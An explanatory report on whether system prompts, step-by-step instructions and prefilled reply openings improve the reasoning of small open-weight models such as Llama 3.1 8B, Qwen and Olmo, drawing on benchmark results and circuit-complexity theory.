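# How System Prompts Change the Reasoning of Small Open-Weight Language Models

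## What a system prompt is and how a small model reads it

A system prompt is a set of instructions, placed before a user's question, for how a language model should behave. It stays the same from one question to the next. A company might use it to set a tone or list forbidden subjects, and a researcher might use it to ask for careful, step-by-step work. Anyone can rewrite it in a minute without the data and hardware needed for retraining, which is much of its appeal to people who run small open-weight models. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. "Small" here means roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer, small enough to fit on a good laptop and sometimes on a phone.

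Researchers have tested in many ways whether such text makes a small model reason better, and the results are mixed. Understanding them requires some knowledge of what the model does with the text.

### Next-token prediction and frozen weights

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, a piece of a rare one, a few digits or a comma. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs.

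The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns a sequence into those probabilities. Training sets them, and they do not change afterward. A prompt changes the input, and therefore the values the model computes to predict each next token. Because the weights stay the same, nothing from a conversation remains in them after it ends.

Two common ways to pick the token are greedy decoding and sampled decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply each time. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a "temperature" setting has sharpened or flattened them.

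The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters when judging prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would open its reply with a bare number 60% of the time and with the word "First" 40% of the time, and a new system prompt shifts this to 55% and 45%. The greedy reply would still open with a number, but under sampling, five more replies in every hundred would open with "First". If the split shifted to 49% and 51%, the greedy reply would open with "First" instead. A single greedy run can therefore hide a real effect or exaggerate a tiny one.

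A base model is trained only to continue text, so when given an exam question, it may answer it or may write more exam questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. System prompts depend on that further training, because a base model has not been trained to treat one part of its input as instructions about the rest.

### The Llama models and their newer rivals

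This research often uses three models from Meta. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 23 July 2024 and has about 8 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), the data sheet that accompanies the weights, it was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens of publicly available text, with a cutoff of December 2023. Its instruction-tuning data included more than 25 million synthetic examples.

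Llama 3.2 1B and 3B followed on 25 September 2024, with 1.23 and 3.21 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, which covers both sizes, the developers used pruning, which cuts parts out of a larger network, and then distillation to recover the lost performance. In distillation, the small model learns to match a larger model's scores for every possible next token, whereas ordinary training shows it only the token that actually came next. The larger models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Both small models are therefore closely related to the 8B, so testing a prompt on the 3B and the 8B does not give two fully independent results.

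Instruction tuning then ran in several rounds. Each round trained the model on example replies, generated new candidate replies and kept the better ones, and trained on pairs of replies, one preferable to the other.

By late 2026 the three Llama models are old. In March, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, rated Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B and 4B as the most intelligent multimodal models under 15 billion parameters. They scored 69% and 65% on MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text. The Llama models take only text, so they can't be compared directly on this test. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* reports that the Qwen3.5 family has eight members and starts below one billion parameters. On 1 December, Local Model Watch reported in *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) that the Allen Institute for AI had released Olmicro, a new family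 of small base models. Meta's newer Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face presented in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), is larger than the Llama models, with 30 billion parameters.

Unlike the Llama models, the newer Qwen3.8 27B has a setting for how much reasoning it writes. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, a ranking with a looser sense of "small", lists it several times, at low, medium and extra-high effort. With the Llama models, users have to control the amount of reasoning through the prompt. That makes them good subjects for studying prompts, but the results may not carry over to newer models.

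### One prompt, piece by piece

An instruction-tuned Llama model receives its system prompt and the user's question as one string, joined by a set of fixed markers called a chat template. Meta's prompt format guide, *Llama 3.1*, includes a complete example, and Llama 3.2 1B and 3B use the same format.

The string begins with a start-of-text marker, followed by a header that consists of an opening marker, the word "system" and a closing marker. The system message contains a line giving December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, a line giving 23 July 2024 as today's date, and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". An end-of-turn marker follows the message. The user's turn has the same structure, with the word "user" in the header and the question "What is the capital of France?" as the message. The string ends with a header containing the word "assistant". The model continues from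 there until it produces an end-of-turn marker, and the software then stops generation.

A base model gets none of this apparatus, only the start marker and the text to continue.

According to Meta's *Llama 3*, the system message is optional, so "no system prompt" and "the default system prompt" are different inputs, and a study has to state which one is its baseline. The prompt always ends with the assistant header. Any text after that header counts as the start of the reply, so researchers can write the reply's first words themselves, a technique called prefilling.

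Choi, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning*, give the parts letters. The system prompt s holds general guidance meant for many tasks. The user prompt u describes the task at hand, and the query q is the particular case to solve. In the Llama template u and q share the user's message: "Solve this word problem and give a number" would be u, and the word problem would be q. Choi and colleagues write the output as a function, LLM(s, u, q). Since decoding can involve chance, a probability describes the situation more exactly:

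p(y | s, u, q) = p(y₁ | s, u, q) × p(y₂ | s, u, q, y₁) × p(y₃ | s, u, q, y₁, y₂) × …

The left side is the probability of the whole reply y, given the three parts of the input. The right side is the product of the probabilities of each token, given the input and the reply so far. Changing s can change every factor on the right, but it doesn't change the function p, which is fixed by the weights. An early change also carries forward because later tokens depend on it, which helps explain how a few words can start reasoning that the model can already do.

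Changing the system prompt can have a large effect on a model's scores. Choi and colleagues used an automatic search that rewrote a system prompt in response to wrong answers, without changing the model's weights. On 14 tasks not used in the search, the average score rose from 32.2 with the default system prompt to 41.4 with the new one. But the new prompt lowered the same model's scores on two of those tasks, which tested whether answers stay grounded in sources, from 15.1 to 9.5 and from 11.6 to 7.7.

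An instruction can work the same way in the user's message as in the system prompt. Meta's *Llama 3.2*, the guide for the smaller models, gives an example with a long system prompt that contains a description of a function for looking up a user's details and an instruction to reply with only a function call. The guide then moves both into the user's message, and the reply is identical. One example proves little, but it fits the formula, in which s and u are both just tokens to the left of y.

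Training can still teach a model to respond strongly to particular words in the system message. Meta explains that a Llama 3.1 model can answer a request with Python code for other software to run if the system message contains the line "Environment: ipython". Someone who hadn't seen the training data could not guess this from the words.

Long system prompts also slow responses on weak hardware. On a OnePlus 12 phone, Meta measured the 3B model processing a prompt at 21.2 tokens a second and writing at 7.6. At those speeds, a 500-token system prompt delays the first word by about 24 seconds, and 200 tokens of written reasoning take another 26. A compressed version of the model cuts these delays to roughly 6 and 10 seconds. Because the system prompt is the same for every question, software can also store the processed version and reuse it.

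### Written steps, and prompts that prescribe them

A chain-of-thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Suppose a model is asked, "Mia buys three packs of 12 pens and gives away 7. How many does she have left?" It could answer only "29". With a chain-of-thought, it would write "Three packs of 12 make 36 pens. 36 minus 7 is 29. The answer is 29."

A scaffold is a prompt that prescribes several reasoning steps, such as "Restate the problem in your own words. List the numbers it gives. Solve it one step at a time. Check your result against the question, then write the answer on the last line." The scaffold is part of the input, while the chain-of-thought is part of the model's reply. A model can write a chain-of-thought without a scaffold, and it can follow only some of the steps when given one.

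### What the benchmarks count

Four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, carry much of the evidence:

- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, like Mia's pens but usually longer, each with a number as its answer.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- BIG-Bench Hard gathers 23 kinds of task, such as logic puzzles and keeping track of shuffled objects, on which earlier models did worse than the average human rater.
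- HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions and runs each one against tests.

The table gives Meta's own scores for the three models as a rough baseline. It also includes IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with chain-of-thought | 44.4 | 77.7 | 84.5 |
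| MATH, with chain-of-thought | 30.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 |
| IFEval | 59.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |

These scores are for the instruction-tuned versions. The MATH row covers the larger collection, so its scores are not directly comparable to MATH-500 scores. Meta also reports that the 8B model scores 72.6 on HumanEval and that its base version scores 64.2 on BIG-Bench Hard. Scores drop much more steeply from 3B to 1B than from 8B to 3B. The IFEval row matters most for system prompts because a model that often fails to follow a simple, checkable instruction is a poor candidate for a five-step scaffold.

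Meta gives no matching mathematics scores without chain-of-thought, so the mathematics results don't show what the prompt contributed. Its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, give a better indication. Meta ran MMLU once with five example questions in the prompt and once with no examples but with chain-of-thought. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4 with the examples and 73.0 with chain-of-thought, while its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, fell from 68.5 to 65.3. Because two things changed between the runs, the differences can't be attributed entirely to either the examples or the written steps. Still, much the same change of prompt helped one 8-billion-parameter model and hurt another, and the two models differ mainly in their training.

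### Two meanings of "better reasoning"

Reasoning quality can mean how often the final answer is correct, or whether the written steps are sound, with each one following from the problem and the steps before it. The two often go together, but not always. A reply to the pen problem might say "3 times 12 is 38, and 38 minus 9 is 29", which reaches the right answer through two wrong steps. Another reply might correctly reach 29 and then report 92 as its final answer.

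All four benchmarks normally score only the outcome. The faulty reply gets full marks on GSM8K, and HumanEval scores code by running it, regardless of any explanation. A higher benchmark score is therefore evidence of better answers, but it doesn't show whether the steps are sound.

Even the outcome depends somewhat on how it is scored. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 8B lists a score of 30.4, while its later card for Llama 3.2 lists 32.8 for the same 3.1 model. The first card labels the measure "exact match" and the second "accuracy". The two scores differ by 2.4 points, so a reported two-point gain from a new prompt could come from a difference in scoring.

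### What "the prompt alone" leaves out

Researchers can attribute a gain to the prompt only if they keep everything else the same, especially the model's weights. Training can change scores much more than most prompts do. In Meta's tests, Llama 3 8B scored 29.1 on MATH and Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.9, though the two models are the same size. Compression also changes the weights. When Meta stored the 1B model's weights at lower precision without retraining, its GSM8K score fell from 44.4 to 33.1, so a comparison of prompts also needs to use the same precision throughout.

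This report also excludes external tools. The "Environment: ipython" line is only text, but if other software runs the code the model writes and feeds the output back, Python does part of the arithmetic instead of the model.

The same goes for voting, in which the software samples many replies to one question and keeps the most common answer. Voting can raise accuracy without any change to the prompt, but it multiplies the computation required. Meta labels its GSM8K figures as a vote among one reply, which means that no voting was used.

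Worked examples in the prompt are a borderline case. They leave the weights unchanged, but they demonstrate a task, whereas a system prompt gives general instructions. Meta measured its GSM8K scores with eight such examples. The automatic search of Choi and colleagues is another borderline case. The finished system prompt works by itself, but finding it took labelled questions and many trial runs, so its gain better indicates what some prompt can achieve than what a person will get from a first attempt.

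## Why writing out steps helps, and on which tasks

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and it produces each token with one pass through all of them, whether the token completes a familiar proverb or answers a sum. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every position in the text, using the previous layer's numbers for that position and earlier positions. Within a pass, only later layers can use a result computed in layer 10. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the model therefore has to fit all the steps, in order, into those 32 layers to complete the calculation in a single pass.

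Writing a token gets around this limit because the next pass starts at the first layer with that token in its input. A result from the top of the network can get back to the bottom only in this way.

### One problem, solved both ways

This problem has three steps: "A shop has 4 boxes of 17 apples. It sells 29 apples and divides the rest equally among 3 shelves. How many apples go on each shelf?" For simplicity, we assume that each number is one token.

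If the model has to answer immediately, it must multiply 4 by 17 to get 68, subtract 29 to get 39, and divide by 3 to get 13 before it produces any text. It can start multiplying before the question ends, because both numbers appear early. But the subtraction still has to happen in higher layers than the multiplication, and the division in higher layers than the subtraction. If the model hasn't finished by its last layer, it produces a token anyway, perhaps a plausible but wrong number such as 14.

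With written steps, the reply is "4 times 17 is 68. 68 minus 29 is 39. 39 divided by 3 is 13." The pass that produces "68" only has to multiply. The pass that produces "39" reads 68 and 29 from the text and subtracts, and the pass that produces "13" only has to divide. Each operation can use all 32 layers, and the 68 stays in the text for any later step. This takes about 20 passes instead of one. Mistakes also carry forward, so if the model writes 58 for the first result, it will probably subtract 29 from 58.

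A model can sometimes combine two steps in one pass. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a tool that shows which word a model's internal numbers point to at each layer. One test gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, 100 questions that combine two facts, such as what the capital is of the country where a celebrity was born. In one case, the answer, Canberra, ranked first from layer 25 of 34 while the model was processing the question mark, before it wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. A single case doesn't show how common this is, and the model answered only 44 of the 100 questions correctly.

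A system prompt adds tokens to the input but no layers to the model. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer input gives each pass more to process in parallel, while only tokens that the model writes and then processes as input allow more sequential steps. A system prompt can supply a method and make the model start writing, but it can't contain the intermediate results for a question its author has never seen.

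### What the theorems prove

Theorists have made this argument precise by comparing transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates whose inputs and outputs are ones and zeros. Its depth is the number of gates along the longest route that a signal can take through it, and so the number of operations that must happen one after another. In their survey of this work, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue that circuits suit the comparison because a transformer's layers also form a fixed stack of parallel stages.

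The relevant class, TC⁰, contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed however long the input gets, and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs a one when more than half of its inputs are ones. Such circuits can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence. For example, a single MAJORITY gate can check whether a long list has more ones than zeros.

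Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Their proof assumes that the number of digits in the model's internal arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than is practical, so adding digits doesn't seem to let a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰ in one pass.

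Theorists widely believe that tracking five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps lies outside TC⁰, the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one. Writing out steps makes the task easy, because the model can record the new arrangement after each swap.

Two later papers show how far written steps lift the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let t(n) stand for the number of tokens that the model writes before answering a question of length n. They proved that

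TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The right side is the set that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. If the chain grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the question's length, the model can track swaps and carry out any other procedure that moves between a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any fixed power of the question's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

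Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that, even with the low, fixed precision that real models use, T written steps are enough to reproduce any circuit with T gates. They also trained transformers on four tasks. One of these, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, lies in TC⁰ and needed no written steps. The other three included composing permutations, the general form of the swapping task. On these three, models without written steps needed many layers or failed, while models with written steps needed only a few layers.

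### What the theorems leave open about real models

These results don't rule out Llama 3.1 8B solving the apple problem in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their 2022 limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs and mainly to exact solutions, so a model may still solve short cases or get most cases right. The separation between TC⁰ and the harder tasks also rests on conjectures, though most theorists believe them. The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 construction uses an idealised form of attention.

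He and colleagues tested how many steps a model can carry out in one pass. They trained small transformers solely to take a list of rotations and name the final orientation of an object with 60 possible orientations. Without writing anything out, a two-layer model kept track of about 8 rotations, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. One layer can therefore carry out several steps, at least in a model trained specifically for the task.

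General-purpose models did much worse on the same task. He et al. described the rotations in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain-of-thought, none scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. With its full chain-of-thought, the 32B model reached 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight. The contrast with the tiny specialised models suggests that how much a real model can do in one pass depends heavily on what it has learned, and can't be determined by counting its layers.

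The same researchers removed the models' finished chains of thought on MATH-500 and made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 points for Qwen3-32B and three DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Filler of the same length didn't help, so longer replies alone do not explain the gain from writing out steps. The models still got 13% to 33% of answers right, a rough indication of how much of the benchmark they can solve without writing out steps. All four are reasoning models trained to write long chains, so a Llama model without that training might lose less.

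### Which tasks gain

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared prompts asking for steps (chain-of-thought) with prompts asking for the answer alone. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all the other categories combined, the average was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it.

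They then ran 14 models of the time on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while scores on common sense and reading comprehension questions changed little or not at all. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or in the model's reply. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, but this result explains how a modest average gain on a general test can come almost entirely from one kind of question.

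Sprague and colleagues also tested whether written steps help more with planning or with carrying out the plan. They had models turn each GSM8K problem into a short Python program, which served as a plan. The model then either gave the answer directly from the program or worked through the program step by step. Most of the gain came from working through the program in writing, and only a small part came from having the plan. This is what we would expect from the layer account, since a model with only a plan must do all the dependent calculations in a single pass. Running the program in Python usually worked better still.

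These figures are averages over prompts and models from 2024. Sprague and colleagues also note that chain-of-thought uses more computation than a direct answer. A fairer comparison would be with another method that uses as much computation, such as generating several direct answers to differently worded prompts.

More recent tests extend the pattern beyond mathematics. In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tried five kinds of prompt on five instruction-tuned models, asking them to perform data-structure operations such as adding items to a queue and removing them. The plain prompt did worst on average, and adding "Let's think step by step" consistently helped. But keeping track of a sequence is only part of the difficulty. Qwen3-8B scored 0.97 out of 1 on ordinary queues and 0.35 on priority queues, where every item also has a rank that decides when it leaves.

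### A direct test of serial depth

If written steps help by giving the model room for calculations that depend on earlier ones, the gain should grow with the number of those calculations. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, HumanEval and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Each model answered 800 questions per benchmark, except on HumanEval, where it answered all 164, with greedy decoding throughout.

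In one condition, a system prompt asked for a direct answer, and the software cut off the reply at 32 tokens for GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, 64 for MATH, and 256 for HumanEval, where the model needs room to write a function. In the other, a standard chain-of-thought prompt came with a cap of 2,048 tokens. The table shows percent accuracy for direct answers, then for chain-of-thought, followed by the gain in points, which Kurtulush calculated from the unrounded accuracies.

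| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 (+68.0) | 13.8 → 73.6 (+59.9) | 39.9 → 93.8 (+53.9) |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 (+67.5) | 4.7 → 63.3 (+58.6) | 31.9 → 87.3 (+55.4) |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 (+4.6) | 68.8 → 71.3 (+2.5) | 82.0 → 84.4 (+2.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 (0.0) | 82.2 → 85.5 (+3.3) | 94.5 → 95.2 (+0.8) |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 (−28.7) | 51.8 → 61.0 (+9.1) | 62.2 → 85.4 (+23.2) |

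The gains in mathematics are very large, but the token caps may account for part of them. Kurtulush argues that 32 tokens are enough for an answer because the models did well on MMLU and ARC-Challenge under the same limit. But those benchmarks only require a letter, whereas a model given a word problem may start working through it and get cut off before it answers. The two conditions also differ in total computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this difference from that of storing intermediate results.

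The breakdown within each benchmark is better evidence because the caps stay the same. Kurtulush grouped the GSM8K problems by the number of calculator steps in their solutions. Without written steps, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 54.2% of one-step problems, 53.8% of those with two or three steps, 18.0% with four to six and 7.1% with seven or more. With written steps, it solved between 91.5% and 97.9% in every group. If the longer problems were harder in every way, the scores with written steps should have dropped too. The longest group has only 14 problems, but all three models showed the same pattern on MATH, where the number of equations was used as a rough measure of depth.

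A similar breakdown for HumanEval is less trustworthy. Its direct scores for Qwen-2.5-32B average about 16%, while the main result for the same condition is 62.2%. An earlier draft reported 15.9%, before Kurtulush found that leftover formatting tokens had made correct programs crash. The breakdown probably still uses the faulty scores. Another scoring error had made chain-of-thought look harmful on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, because the scoring script took the first capital letter it found as the answer, and a reply that goes through the options usually begins with A.

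Memorised answers don't seem to explain the mathematics results. Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems but keeps the calculations. The gains were 65.4 points for each of the two smaller models and 59.8 for the 32B model.

The results gave less support to the theory behind the study. Before most of the data came in, Kurtulush registered a set of predictions and assigned each benchmark a type of computation and a depth class. GSM8K and MATH counted as deep, MMLU and ARC-Challenge as shallow, and HumanEval as intermediate. One prediction was that written steps would hurt performance on the shallow benchmarks, but they didn't. The plan also called for another model, Gemma-2-27B, to classify 964 of the questions independently. Agreement was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.7.

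Agreement was 96% on GSM8K and 87% on MATH, but 59% on MMLU, 4.3% on HumanEval and 1.5% on ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush argues that the conclusions depend only on the depth classes. This holds for ARC-Challenge, where Gemma mostly chose a different type of shallow task, but not for HumanEval, where Gemma mostly chose the same type as for the deep mathematics tests. The failed check therefore doesn't affect the breakdown by calculator steps, but it undermines the attempt to predict gains for a whole benchmark from its supposed complexity class.

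Kurtulush started from another theorem, about how much a model can compute in one pass. That theorem doesn't fill the gap, because for Qwen-2.5-7B it guarantees failure only on prompts of roughly 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. The paper now presents it as an inspiration for the experiment, not as a source of predictions.

Qwen-2.5-7B's 28.7-point loss on HumanEval is also unexplained. Kurtulush describes it as part of a transition that depends on model size, but Llama, which is only slightly larger, gained 9.1 points, though that gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The direct condition is unusual here too, because 256 tokens is enough to write a whole function, so the comparison is between coding straight away and explaining first. The 7B model beat the 32B in the direct condition, 74.4% to 62.2%, so something besides reasoning ability must affect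 these scores. The cap may be cutting off longer programs. The result is still a warning that a reasoning instruction can make a small model's code worse.

### Whether long chains break small models

Writing out steps can help a model, but it may also introduce errors, because a longer argument has more places to go wrong. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested this in November with 16 open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The first phase uses rules of the form "If A then B. If B then C", with random strings in place of the letters. The model is told that the first item is true and must decide whether the last one is too, answering True, False or Indeterminate. The chains run from 1 to 128 rules, with 20 questions at each length.

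Llama and the other four small instruction-tuned models got every question right at 128 rules. This is weak evidence that length does no harm, because the correct answer in this phase is always True. A model could get full marks by answering True whenever the rules look orderly, without following any of them. The instruction-tuned models also had at most 128 tokens for their replies, far too few to write out 128 steps, so we can learn little from their scores about long written chains.

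The small reasoning models had thousands of tokens to work with, and only one clearly lost accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained to write long reasoning, got 14 of 20 questions right at 128 rules. With so few questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%. Qwen3.5 9B made no mistakes.

The second phase keeps the chain at four rules and adds irrelevant ones. Llama got 18 of 20 right with 32 irrelevant rules, below the 95% threshold, so its test ended there. The correct answer is again always True, so the two errors show that Llama wasn't giving that answer automatically. Most of the other models passed with 32 irrelevant rules, and some with 128. Irrelevant rules seem to have hurt Llama's accuracy more than extra steps did, though two errors are weak evidence.

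In the third phase, the prompt contains a contradiction. A chain of five rules implies that an item is true, but another line states that it is false, so the expected answer is Indeterminate. Llama and the other small instruction-tuned models each got 0 of 40. Larger models with 24 and 27 billion parameters got one right in 640 combined attempts. Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scoring 72.5% and Qwen3.5 9B scoring 42.5%. Qwen3.5 9B detected the contradiction in 60% of cases when it came after the chain and in 25% when it came before, but some other models did better when it came first.

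Llama may be able to detect contradictions despite these results. The prompt calls the model "a flawless logical reasoning engine" and lists the three permitted answers, but it never explains that Indeterminate applies when rules conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so True is a defensible reply. Islam and colleagues accept that their results may reflect how the models interpreted the labels, and they call for tests with balanced answers and differently worded prompts. A good first test would add a sentence telling the model to answer Indeterminate if any rules conflict.

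## How a few words start step-by-step reasoning

The phrase "Let's think step by step" can raise a small model's score, even though it contains no information about the problem, such as a method or intermediate results. This is probably because the model learned to write worked solutions during training, and the phrase makes such text more likely. On this view, a prompt selects among behaviours the model already has. The training text also contains answer keys, quizzes and lists of further problems, any of which can plausibly follow a mathematics question.

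Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this view in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by fixing the first one or two tokens of a model's reply. They worked mostly with Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has released the model's training data as well as its weights, so outsiders can edit the data, repeat part of the training and see what changes.

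### Separating the opening from the rest

Let x be the prompt, c the opening of the reply and y everything after it. The probability of the whole reply is then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

The chance that a model gives a particular response depends on how likely it is to begin with that response's opening words and how likely it is to then continue with the rest. A model can reason well after a good opening and still score badly because it seldom produces one.

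Olmo's replies to MATH-500 show how much the opening matters. The prompt's last sentence had no full stop, so most replies began by supplying it. In 29% of 2,000 replies, a blank line came next, and 71.6% of these replies were correct. Another 56% continued with a single line break, and only 24.8% of those were correct. The remaining 15% began in other ways and were correct 45.6% of the time. Weighting the three accuracies by their shares gives the model's overall score:

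0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6 ≈ 41.5

After the blank line, the next word was nearly always "Okay". After the single line break, it was most often "Answer" or "Problem". Replies that began with "Answer" were correct 14% of the time, and those that began with "Problem" were correct 1% of the time.

On the 340 problems where the model used both a blank line and some other opening, the blank-line replies were still correct 47 percentage points more often. This suggests that the gap isn't just due to the model starting differently on easy problems. To test whether the opening causes the difference, Wang and colleagues prefilled it and let the model write the rest.

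### Searching for an opening without an answer key

The search began with openings the model was already likely to produce. The software extended candidates one token at a time, kept the 40 most probable at each step, and ranked them by their average probability over 100 training problems. The top 20 went on to the second stage.

There, the model wrote 16 replies to each of 30 problems after every candidate opening. Wang and colleagues chose the opening whose final answers agreed most, which they measured by entropy:

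H = −Σ p̂(a) log₂ p̂(a)

Here p̂(a) is the share of the 16 replies that give answer a. H is 0 if all 16 replies agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. H averaged 0.44 with the winning opening, compared with 1.46 when the model chose its own openings.

Agreement among a model's answers is only a proxy for accuracy, because a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. It still worked well here. When the researchers later tested 500 openings on MATH-500, the one chosen by agreement ranked eighth, 1.1 points behind the best. That opening consisted of a full stop with a blank line, which Olmo treats as one token, and the word "Okay".

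### What two tokens changed

Prefilling those two tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. It also raised the model's score from 45% to 86% on GSM8K and from 50% to 70% on HumanEval, although the search had used only math problems.

In one problem, the 834 students who take music make up two-thirds of a school, and the model has to find the total number of students. When the reply began with "Answer", the model wrote 1,002 and stopped after five tokens. When the reply began with "Okay", the model worked through the problem in 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1,251.

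The model gained 36 points on MATH-500 even though the prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem "step by step". That instruction may have left so much room for improvement because base models aren't trained to follow instructions.

Without the cue, Olmo solved 94.0% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, and the cue raised this only to 95.4%. The cue made successful reasoning more frequent but added little to the range of problems Olmo could solve given enough attempts.

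The word "Okay" wasn't essential. The full stop and blank line alone scored 77%, and "Okay" without them scored 75%. Ten openings made of randomly chosen tokens scored between 27% and 47%. Wang and colleagues also ran an automatic search that had access to the correct answers and could generate openings of any length. It returned "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67%. They ran the search only once, so a longer search might have found a better opening.

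Text that looks like reasoning can also fail to reach an answer. When the reply opened with a line break and the word "Problem", accuracy fell to 6%. In one example, the model restated the task and listed the steps for solving it but never calculated the answer.

The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 for other base models. The two Qwen3 models received a differently worded prompt, which also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

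| Base model | Prefilled opening | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | full stop, blank line, "The" | 19.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | "To determine" | 54.9 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | "Alright," | 72.2 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | "To" | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | full stop, blank line, "Okay" | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had extra training on mathematical text and usually writes out solutions anyway, so it had less to gain.

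Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Without a cue, 94% of its replies contained no answer that the scoring software could extract. Four worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 19%, but with those examples in place, every cue they tried lowered it. They suggest that the model's training data may have presented reasoning differently. This fits the selection view, since a cue can't select an association that the model never learned. The result doesn't show that the instruction-tuned version lacks useful cues.

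### Longer replies don't explain the gain

The cue lengthened Olmo's average reply from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so some of the improvement could come from extra computation. Wang and colleagues checked this in several ways. Some openings made replies about twice as long as the cue did, but the model still scored lower than it did with no prefilled opening.

They also cut all the replies off at the same number of tokens and scored what remained. The model scored higher with the cue than without it at every limit from 1,000 tokens upward. This is a fair test of accuracy at a given length, although the model had no information about the limit and so couldn't shorten its work to fit.

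Without the cue, Olmo had to generate nine replies, with the most common answer taken as final, to match the accuracy of a single reply with the cue. The nine replies used 6.7 times as many tokens as the single reply.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training changes its weights to favour the kinds of reply that earned a reward. The Allen Institute trained a version of Olmo-3-7B this way, rewarding correct answers. That version scores 75% on MATH-500, slightly below the base model, which had none of this training but was given two prefilled tokens.

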